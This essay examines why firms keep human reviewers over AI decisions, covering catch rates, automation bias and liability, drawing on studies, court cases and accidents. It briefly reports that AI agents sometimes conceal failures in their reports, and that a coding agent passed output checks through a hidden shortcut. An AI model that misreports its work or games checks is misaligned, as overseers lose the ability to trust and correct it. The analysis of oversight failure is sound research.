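# Why firms keep people in automated decisions: accuracy, blame, insurance and reputation

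## What counts as keeping a human in an automated decision?

Human review of automated decisions means that a person checks, approves or overrules what a machine has decided or proposed. Hospitals, government agencies, insurers and many other organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft decisions, and many of them pay a reviewer to check those decisions before or after they take effect. Reviewers cost money and slow decisions down, so a firm that employs one presumably benefits in some way.

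A simple example of the arrangement is Project Nemo, which the insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under AUD$500 for food spoiled in storms and other natural catastrophes. Coverager's *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims* describes seven AI agents, programs that each carry out one step of the work, such as checking the customer's cover, verifying the weather, screening for fraud or calculating the payout. An audit agent then summarizes what the others decided for a human adjuster, who decides whether to pay. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a claim reaches that final review less than five minutes after the customer files it, and claims that used to take several days now take a day or a few hours. Most of the remaining time therefore comes after the software has finished, and presumably some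 of it is spent waiting for the adjuster.

Allianz may pay the adjuster to catch mistakes, but the adjuster works from a summary that the system itself produced, and even a few minutes of skilled attention are a real expense against a claim of a few hundred dollars. Allianz says that the handler who uses Insurance Copilot, another of its claims tools, both verifies the information and maintains accountability by making the final call. A firm could get either benefit without the other. In Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, emphasizes accountability, explaining that the agents recommend and a claims professional always carries the ultimate responsibility.

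The insurer does not apply this everywhere. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that software alone processed 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance in 2025. The two cases differ in country, product and system, so comparing them cannot isolate the reason for the different treatment. The comparison does rule out a company-wide principle that a person must approve every payment.

### Every case, live monitoring, or a sample

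The usual phrase, "human in the loop", is too broad. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define such a human as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, but they call this definition misleading because people affect these systems in many other ways. It helps to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When people review every case, as in Project Nemo, no decision takes effect until someone approves it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reserve the phrase "human in the loop" for this arrangement and treat it as an extreme form of oversight.

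When a person monitors the software and can intervene, its decision goes through unless the person stops it. Engineers call this "human on the loop", which *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes as a human who could intervene but does not have to. The handling of the German pet claims falls between monitoring and full review. The software sends uncertain cases to human experts and settles the rest, so no one checks its high-confidence mistakes before payment.

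In an after-the-fact audit, people review a sample of the software's decisions after they have taken effect. This is usually too late for a customer whose claim the software wrongly refused, unless the firm reopens the file. The firm gets an estimate of how often the system is wrong and a chance to fix it.

Any of these can be nominal, meaning that the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability* gives the example of a hospital that trains physicians to review an AI's suggestions. The hospital does not have an adequate control if the physicians have no time, or could not have reached a sound judgement on their own. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking where the person stands in the process, what they can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect. A good test for Project Nemo would be how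 often adjusters change a payout that the agents proposed, and how often they are right to.

Rules can list what a reviewer should be able to do without ensuring that the reviewer can do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the European Union's AI Act as expecting overseers of high-risk systems to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the machine, interpret its outputs and override them. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether a person can realistically do this at each decision. They note that people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

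That last failure, inattention, is different from being a nominal reviewer. The pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021, had instruments and full authority over the aircraft. According to the JOLT Digest, an online law publication at Harvard, they failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes when the autothrottle malfunctioned, and by the time the autopilot disengaged they could not recover. A firm can fix nominal review by changing the reviewer's job, but inattention in a real reviewer is harder to fix because a reliable machine gives the person so little to do.

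### What a firm might be paying for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human may fill in an automated system, from correcting errors to adding friction. They wrote for regulators, and a firm that has to justify paying someone counts fewer roles.

One reason is accuracy, because the reviewer finds errors that would have cost the firm money. Having a person involved may also shift some of the blame for a bad decision away from the firm, sometimes onto the reviewer, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish would then call a "moral crumple zone". An insurer may charge less, or agree to cover the firm at all, if a person signs off. Customers may also prefer a company where a person makes the decision, and pay for it or stay longer.

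Whether blame can really move depends on the law, and four terms recur.

A party is liable for negligence when it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. A firm sued for negligence can point to its human reviewer as evidence of care, and if the court agrees that the care was reasonable, the person harmed bears the loss.

Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. The firm pays however careful it was, so a reviewer helps only by preventing the harm.

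Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work. If the adjuster carelessly refuses a valid claim, Allianz still owes the money. Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Liability* quotes an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website that applies the same rule to companies that hire human writers, which are liable for their writers' inaccuracies. The essay argues that a company should remain liable when it uses AI for the same work.

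An indemnity is a contractual promise to reimburse another party's losses. A software vendor, for instance, might indemnify an insurer only if a person checks the output.

Vicarious liability matters most here because it weakens the simplest version of the blame explanation. A firm can't easily shift its liability onto an ordinary employee, since the law holds the firm responsible for what its employees do at work. It can shift liability much more easily to a self-employed physician or an outside accountant with a licence and perhaps their own insurance.

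Sometimes a firm keeps a person in a decision because the law requires it, and this fifth reason can look like any of the other four. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives the example of company accounts. AI can draft the numbers, but under the rules of the Indian accountants' institute, only a human chartered accountant can certify the financial statements. That accountant may well catch errors and bears severe liability for a wrong certificate, and clients may find the signature reassuring. An observer could mistake any of these for the firm's reason for keeping the accountant, when the firm has no lawful alternative.

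Legal pressure that stops short of requiring a human reviewer makes it harder to say what counts. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law grants certain rights, including a right to an explanation, only over decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives firms a motive to add a person to the process, however little that person contributes. The British regulator says the human input must be meaningful, but outsiders will rarely know whether it is. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that US state regulators are piloting a tool in 12 states to assess how insurers use AI. The pilot does not require insurers to employ a reviewer, but an insurer that expects questions may find it easiest to point to a human adjuster.

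### The retention condition

Where the law leaves the choice open, the firm faces a comparison between what the reviewer brings in and what the reviewer costs. Suppose the firm decides n cases in a year and the AI gets a share p of them wrong. The reviewer finds and corrects a share c of those errors, the catch rate, so a share p(1 − c) of all cases stays wrong. Reviewers also do damage, because now and then one overrules an output that was right. If f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils in this way, the error rate that remains after review is

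e = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Let L be the average loss to the firm from each error that gets through. For an insurer that could be an overpayment, or the cost of a complaint and a corrected payment after a wrong refusal. The accuracy gain, A, is the drop in the error rate multiplied by the number of cases and the loss on each:

A = nL(p − e)

Substituting for e gives A = nL[pc − (1 − p)f]. The reviewer improves accuracy only if they catch more errors than they introduce, so A can be negative.

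The blame gain, B, concerns the errors that are left. They cost nLe in total, and s is the share of that loss which the reviewer's presence moves off the firm:

B = s·n·L·e

The loss might fall on a licensed professional, on that professional's insurer, or on a customer who can no longer prove negligence. For an employed adjuster, vicarious liability keeps s close to zero. Inside the company, the adjuster may still take the blame in place of the manager who bought the software, which protects the manager but does not reduce the firm's loss.

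The insurance gain, I, is the value of lower premiums or wider cover. The revenue gain, R, is the extra profit from customers who come, stay or pay more because a person decides. W is the cost of the reviewer, which includes wages, training and the price of delay. The firm keeps the reviewer if

A + B + I + R > W

B rises with e. A reviewer who approves everything neither corrects nor introduces errors, so e equals p, A is zero, and B is s·n·L·p. If s is large, a firm can profit from a reviewer who never changes a decision. Giving that reviewer more time would raise W, and part of any improvement in accuracy would go to whoever now bears the loss.

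The formula makes simplifications that matter later. It treats a missed error and a spoiled output as equally costly. It also uses an average loss, which obscures the rare disasters that worry insurers most. If the firm is already insured against these errors, the insurer bears part of the loss, so L, A and B are all smaller. The firm also has more than two options, since live monitoring and sample audits each have their own catch rate and cost. A cheap audit that catches few errors may be a better choice than a careful adjuster who catches many.

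### Two opposed predictions

People disagree about whether competition will push humans out of organisations' decisions altogether. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it will. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions, they write, companies that keep strict human oversight will probably fall well behind those that hand over substantial control, and may become uncompetitive. They also doubt that people could oversee AI labour closely, because it will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex to follow.

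Narayanan and Kapoor predict instead that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They concede that races to cut safety have been common across industries, but argue that such races happen when firms can push the costs of accidents onto others, and end once regulation, including liability, makes firms bear those costs.

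Their best evidence is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. That evidence covers only a handful of companies, in a business where a crash is easy to trace to the car. They admit that social media went differently, partly because nobody could firmly attribute the harm to the product. Insurance claims fall between the two, because a customer can easily trace a wrong refusal to the insurer, but few people go to court over a claim as small as a freezer of spoiled food.

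In the retention condition, Kulveit and colleagues expect W to grow as rivals speed up and c to fall as the work outruns the reviewer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect L to stay high and remain with the firm. Kulveit and colleagues' view also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while p was still substantial, a competent reviewer would still be worth the wage.

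The two camps disagree less about human review of every case than their conclusions suggest. Even Narayanan and Kapoor think such review mostly either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor, and they put their hopes in monitoring, auditing and engineered safeguards such as automatic shut-offs. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether these lighter forms of oversight will survive and amount to control. Counting reviewers will not settle this, because a firm that keeps a person in the decision for the sake of B keeps little human control over it.

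## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Accuracy is the easiest to test of the four gains a firm might get from a reviewer, because researchers can run the same cases with and without the person. The results of hundreds of such tests seem to conflict, mostly because they use different baselines to judge the person and the AI working together.

Some studies compare a person and an AI working together with the person working alone, which helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software. Others compare the pair with the AI alone, which helps a firm that already has the software decide whether to keep the reviewer. The accuracy gain, A, uses this second comparison. A stricter test compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone, and researchers call it "synergy" when the pair outperforms both.

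An AI can make people more accurate even when it would do better without them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a test in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone got 55% right, the AI alone got 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction before choosing got 69%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, and removing the people would have raised accuracy by another 4. In the terms of the retention condition, p is 27% and e is 31%, so A is negative.

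That experiment is one of 106 that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The meta-analysis used Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Across 370 comparisons, people working with a machine scored 0.64 higher than people working alone. They scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the machine (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

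The average combines two opposite results. When the person alone did better than the AI alone, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One team repeated its fake-review experiment with photographs of birds, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was again 73% accurate. People identified 81% of the birds unaided and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, reviewers help least where software already outperforms staff, which is where firms are most tempted to automate.

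The type of work mattered too. On tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, person and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, they did better by 0.19, but this could be chance because there were only 34 comparisons. Approving a claim or a diagnosis is a choice among options. The person had the final say in over 95% of the systems, so the setup is fairly close to what a reviewer does.

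### Results with stronger models

Most of those experiments used older, narrower software than the language models that firms now deploy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with almost entirely different studies, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. A person and machine working together outperformed the person alone by an effect size of 0.53, but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

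AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A more serious limit is that only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can be used to measure whether AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI.

Medical trials follow the same pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians GPT-4, then a leading model, and others only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of the literature, reports that GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' performance, although it did well by itself. It also describes a randomised trial from 2026 in which physicians consulted the AI either before or after forming their own view. Both groups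 did better than physicians with conventional resources, but the collaboration showed no advantage over the AI alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives counts detailed enough to put numbers into the retention condition. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows the guideline or textbook passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer and sources, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 correct answers.

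Chanda and colleagues note that the physicians still did not exceed CORA's accuracy. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). In 48 of those the physician had started with the right answer, and in 31 of the 48 the physician kept it. In the other 44 the physician also started with a wrong answer, and none of them corrected it. The physicians caught 31 of the 92 errors, a catch rate of 34%. They also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, mostly because they kept their own initial wrong answer. That makes f about 10%. After review there were 128 errors (17.4%), compared with 92 for CORA alone.

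These were written exam-style questions, so the physicians could not examine a patient or order a test. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could host itself. It scored 93.0% on a larger set of questions when it ran on the stronger GPT-5 instead. A better model leaves fewer errors for the physician to find, but nothing in the study suggests the physician would find a larger share of them.

Outside medicine, *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They did not always act on the problems they noticed, and revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases without one. A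 firm benefits only from errors that someone corrects, so the 44% figure probably overstates how much this kind of review helps.

### How a prompt changes what the reviewer looks for

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. Much of it arises in how people search for information before they decide, though it can look like laziness.

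Radiologists reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, can use software that marks areas that might be cancer. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* separates a search stage from a decision stage. In the search stage, the reader looks first at the marked area and gives the rest of the image less attention. This helps the reader find the cancer faster if the mark is in the right place, but makes them more likely to miss a cancer somewhere else. In the decision stage, the reader has found a lump and has to say what it is. In one of the experiments, readers were more likely to call a cancer benign when the software's mark was wrong, although the same laboratory did not find this every time.

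The software can also mislead by marking nothing, because a reader who expects it to mark cancers may treat an unmarked image as clean. *The message matters* reports that, across earlier experiments, correct marks reduced the number of missed cancers, but when the software failed to mark a cancer, people missed more than they would have without it.

In mammography, these effects reached patients on a large scale. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare soon began paying for it. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

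Reading tests had given some grounds for optimism. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists reread 120 screening cases that earlier readers had judged clear, including those of 31 women whose cancer was found before their next screening. With the software's marks, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2% without them, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. The software had marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases, so readers had to dismiss many false alarms to benefit from the correct marks.

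Clinics did not see the same gain. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a study of 430,000 screening mammograms from 43 community clinics in three US states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies than before but found no more cancers. The breast-imaging review adds that the radiologists' overall accuracy fell. It also cites a 2011 study in which the software led to more recalls, with no increase in sensitivity and no difference in the stage or size of the invasive tumours. Medicare stopped paying extra for computer-aided readings in 2018.

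In a 2004 experiment described by Works in Progress, 20 breast-screening specialists read a set of films with software prompts switched on, and a new group read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while the other group found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers that the software had not marked, and many readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Some of the difference may be due to the readers themselves, since the two groups were made up of different people.

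The old software was poor, but modern systems persuade people in ways that marks on a film could not. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. Among physicians who started out right when CORA was wrong, those who saw no support in the sources kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the wrong answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small and the citations were not randomly assigned, but the difference is large. A passage about the right disease and drug looked like proof even though it did not establish the answer.

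Training doesn't remove the problem either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose version of ChatGPT gave advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose version gave advice without them.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

How well people search depends partly on prevalence, the proportion of cases with something wrong in them. After looking through a few hundred clean cases, a person expects the next one to be clean too, so they stop looking sooner and need more evidence before they trust a suspicion.

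Reviewers become less vigilant partly as a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a reviewer performs like the experts in *EduPanel*, querying 44% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If 20% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer raises 88 justified queries and 80 mistaken ones. If 2% are wrong, the reviewer raises about 9 justified queries and 98 mistaken ones. A reviewer who is wrong in eleven of every twelve queries will learn to query fewer outputs, and the catch rate, c, will fall. So p and c in the retention condition are not independent, and c probably drops as the AI improves.

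*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) likewise argues that reviewers in institutions that review documents check less when errors are rare, and miss a disproportionate share of the rare ones. AI reviewers may do the same. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial briefs that another AI had drafted, and could look up lines in the original accounts. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. It made fewer lookups when the experimenters told it that errors were less common.

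In theory, this could go far enough that a better AI leads to worse results. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI always improves their joint output. If the worker overrates it, a more capable AI lowers joint output over some range, because the worker withdraws more effort than the improvement justifies. Qi and Wang derive this mathematically and do not test it on real workers, but the missed cancers fit the mechanism.

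### Reviewing an agent that takes many steps

A radiologist can at least see the whole image, but the reviewer of an AI agent's work often sees only the final result of the steps it planned and carried out. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each right 99% of the time, and the steps fail independently, about 18% of its runs will contain at least one mistake.

A mistake may not show in the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the numbers fell within the permitted range and would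 have passed a check of the output. The laboratory found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher had a quick way to check the labels. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of the two should show opposite waves, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check is sensible, but it misses labels that are off by one video frame. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks right.

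Reviewers can look for mistakes by reading everything the agent did, but this scales badly. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to name the two cities where US presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person could probably have answered the question in a few minutes with a list and a map.

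People therefore take shortcuts. Drawing on earlier research, Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal their failures in their reports. A system's own summary is thus a poor place to look for its mistakes, but the adjuster in Project Nemo works from roughly that. With a small claim, the adjuster could still open the policy and the customer's file if there is time.

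Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two works are not independent. Neither measures how often reviewers catch mistakes, but they show that a reviewer can approve a correct answer reached by a wrong method. The same method could give a wrong answer in the next case, when the stand-in fly is less typical.

### When reviewers do add accuracy

Reviewers most clearly catch mistakes when they have information that the software lacks. Works in Progress quotes a radiologist whose software labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image. Anyone who knows that the patient has had an operation can correct that at once. An insurance adjuster can similarly get missing information by ringing the customer. Most laboratory experiments give the person and the AI the same information, so they probably understate what a reviewer with access to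 the rest of the file can contribute.

Reviewers also do better if they form a view before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched each mammogram unaided before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. When the marks were correct, however, those who first searched unaided missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks from the start.

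Breast screening has a human version of this arrangement, called double reading, in which two clinicians read every film. Works in Progress describes a comparison of ten trials of computer aids with seventeen studies of double reading. The software did not increase the number of cancers found, and it led clinics to call back 10% more women. Adding a second clinician increased the number of cancers found and slightly reduced the number of women called back.

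However, a reviewer who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer has to work through the whole case, so the firm loses most of the time the AI was meant to save. Forming a view first also doesn't guarantee better results. Physicians using CORA committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and they still caught only a third of its errors.

Time matters for the same reason. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Unlike most of the evidence on reviewing, this comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. But the examiners were reviewing applications written by people, so the research shows the effect of shorter reviews and doesn't measure automation bias.

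A firm could also have its reviewers check only the cases where the software is unsure, as Allianz does with pet insurance in Germany. Some regulators already require something similar. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photograph is poor.

The CORA results suggest what this can achieve. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians saw support in its sources, and on 65.8% when they did not. In roughly the same two groups, the physicians' own final answers were right 87.7% and 65.5% of the time, so they did worse than CORA on the well-supported answers and about the same on the others. Having them review only the others would have avoided most of the harm, but on these figures their review would not have improved those answers. The support ratings also came from the physicians themselves,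 and a firm would need software that could rate support as well as they did.

In the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did better relative to the stronger partner alone when they divided the work to some degree. They treat this as a pattern to test, not as proof of a cause, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that divided the work. A firm that wants accuracy from its staff may do better to give them the part of the work that the AI does badly than to have them check all of it.

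### What catch rate to assume

The evidence suggests that experts who check plausible AI output catch roughly a third to a half of its mistakes. CORA's physicians caught 34% and the teaching experts caught 44%, while the extremes were 29% for small mistakes and 55% for large ones. The rate can be much higher under favourable conditions. Physicians resisted unsupported wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases (92%), but they already had the right answer.

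The catch rate could be higher or lower in live work. In the teaching study, about a quarter of the ratings that experts checked contained a planted error. That is a far higher share than most firms would tolerate in a system in use, and rarer errors are easier to miss. But a reviewer at a firm may know the customers and the type of case well. Laboratory scores are also a weak guide to which individuals will do well in live work. Works in Progress mentions a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a test set bore almost no relation to their accuracy with actual patients.

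The catch rate alone doesn't settle whether the reviewer improves accuracy, because of the good outputs that reviewers spoil. Setting the accuracy gain to zero gives the error rate at which the two effects cancel out:

p = f / (c + f)

If the teaching experts had acted on every query, their review would have made the average decision worse at machine error rates below about 19%. For CORA's physicians the threshold is about 24%, nearly twice CORA's actual error rate.

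That calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which few firms would accept. Rechecking a valid claim takes an insurer a little time, but missing a serious fraud or a cancer can be ruinous. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a spoiled output, c is multiplied by ten in the formula, and the teaching experts' break-even point falls from 19% to about 2%.

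## Who takes the blame when a reviewed decision goes wrong?

Expert reviewers seem to miss at least half of an AI's mistakes, so a firm that employs one still faces losses. The blame gain, B, is the part of those losses that having a reviewer shifts to someone else. It can be large for some firms and close to zero for others, depending mostly on who is legally responsible for the reviewer.

### The moral crumple zone

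In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up bearing the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but they were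 acting on false information, and the plant's managers had known about a clogging problem for weeks without shutting down the reactor.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. American news outlets focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had started to replace the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

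Elish finds that aviation rules help to put the blame on pilots. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and a US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure counts as the pilot's.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer's software. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and after months of inquiry investigators had already traced the fault by the time newspapers reported the accidents. She infers that operators are more likely to be blamed right after a highly publicised accident, when the public knows what the operator did but not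 yet why.

Elish writes that the operator may end up taking the blame "accidentally or intentionally", but almost all of her explanation is about how this happens by accident. Certification rules, confusing control panels and hurried reporting are enough to produce the pattern, and she offers no evidence that anyone at Airbus or Three Mile Island put people there to absorb blame. A few famous accidents also can't show how common the pattern is. She says explicitly that she is writing about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Those perceptions can still save a firm money because, as Elish suggests, people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights.

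### The Tempe crash

Another of Elish's cases was still open when she published. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over in an emergency. Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

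The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The board faulted Uber for weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Managers could check whether drivers were paying attention but rarely did, and the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

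Prosecutors treated the company and the driver differently. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber still settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Blaming Vasquez may have helped the company avoid criminal charges, though a prosecution might have failed anyway.

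There is also no sign that Uber hired her to be a scapegoat. It needed a driver because its unfinished software could not drive alone. A company that cared mainly about catching the software's errors would probably have kept the second crew member and watched the camera footage. Uber did neither, which is consistent with wanting somebody to blame but also with saving money.

### Why blaming an employee saves little

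When a firm employs its reviewer, vicarious liability keeps s, the share of the loss that the firm avoids, close to zero. The employer can in principle compensate the customer and then recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers compensated the father and then sued the son in the company's name, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the insurers. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. Few employees could pay for a serious error anyway.

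A firm can also be liable when no employee takes part in the decision. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

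If an Air Canada call-centre agent had carelessly given the same wrong answer, the airline would probably have owed the same amount. B compares what the firm pays with a person in the decision and what it pays without one, and here the two are equal. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the sum was tiny, but it applied the conventional reasoning that a company is responsible for what it tells customers on its own website.

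Blaming an employee can still protect a firm from penalties that go beyond compensation. In many US states, a court can award punitive damages against an employer only if a manager took part in the wrong or approved it, or recklessly hired someone unfit for the job. In many legal systems, courts can also convict a company of certain crimes only if somebody senior was at fault. The firm is therefore better off if a court finds that an adjuster was careless than if it finds that executives bought software they knew to be unreliable. But the firm may lose this protection if a claimant's lawyers show that the adjuster had, say, only ninety seconds for each file, because that is evidence against the executives.

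### Vendors, hospitals and contractors

Blame moves more easily between separate businesses, because vicarious liability generally stops at a firm's own employees.

A software vendor can require in its contract that the customer check the output. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have told customers to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Combined with a cap on damages, such a term leaves most of the loss with the customer. Elish recounts that Tesla took a similar approach in 2015, when it proposed requiring drivers to approve each lane change with the turn signal. The vendor benefits from a reviewer paid by the customer. This explains why vendors like to sell AI as an assistant, but not why customers employ the reviewer, unless the vendor's indemnity depends on the review.

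American medical law gives vendors a further reason to want a doctor between their product and the patient. A manufacturer must normally warn users about its product's dangers. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which a federal appeals court named in 1966, the maker of a prescription drug meets this duty by warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. The reason is that the doctor knows the patient, weighs the risks and decides. A company that sells diagnostic software could argue that the radiologist is its learned intermediary, since the radiologist knows how often the software is wrong and decides what to do with its output. The vendor would lose that argument if the hospital removed the radiologist.

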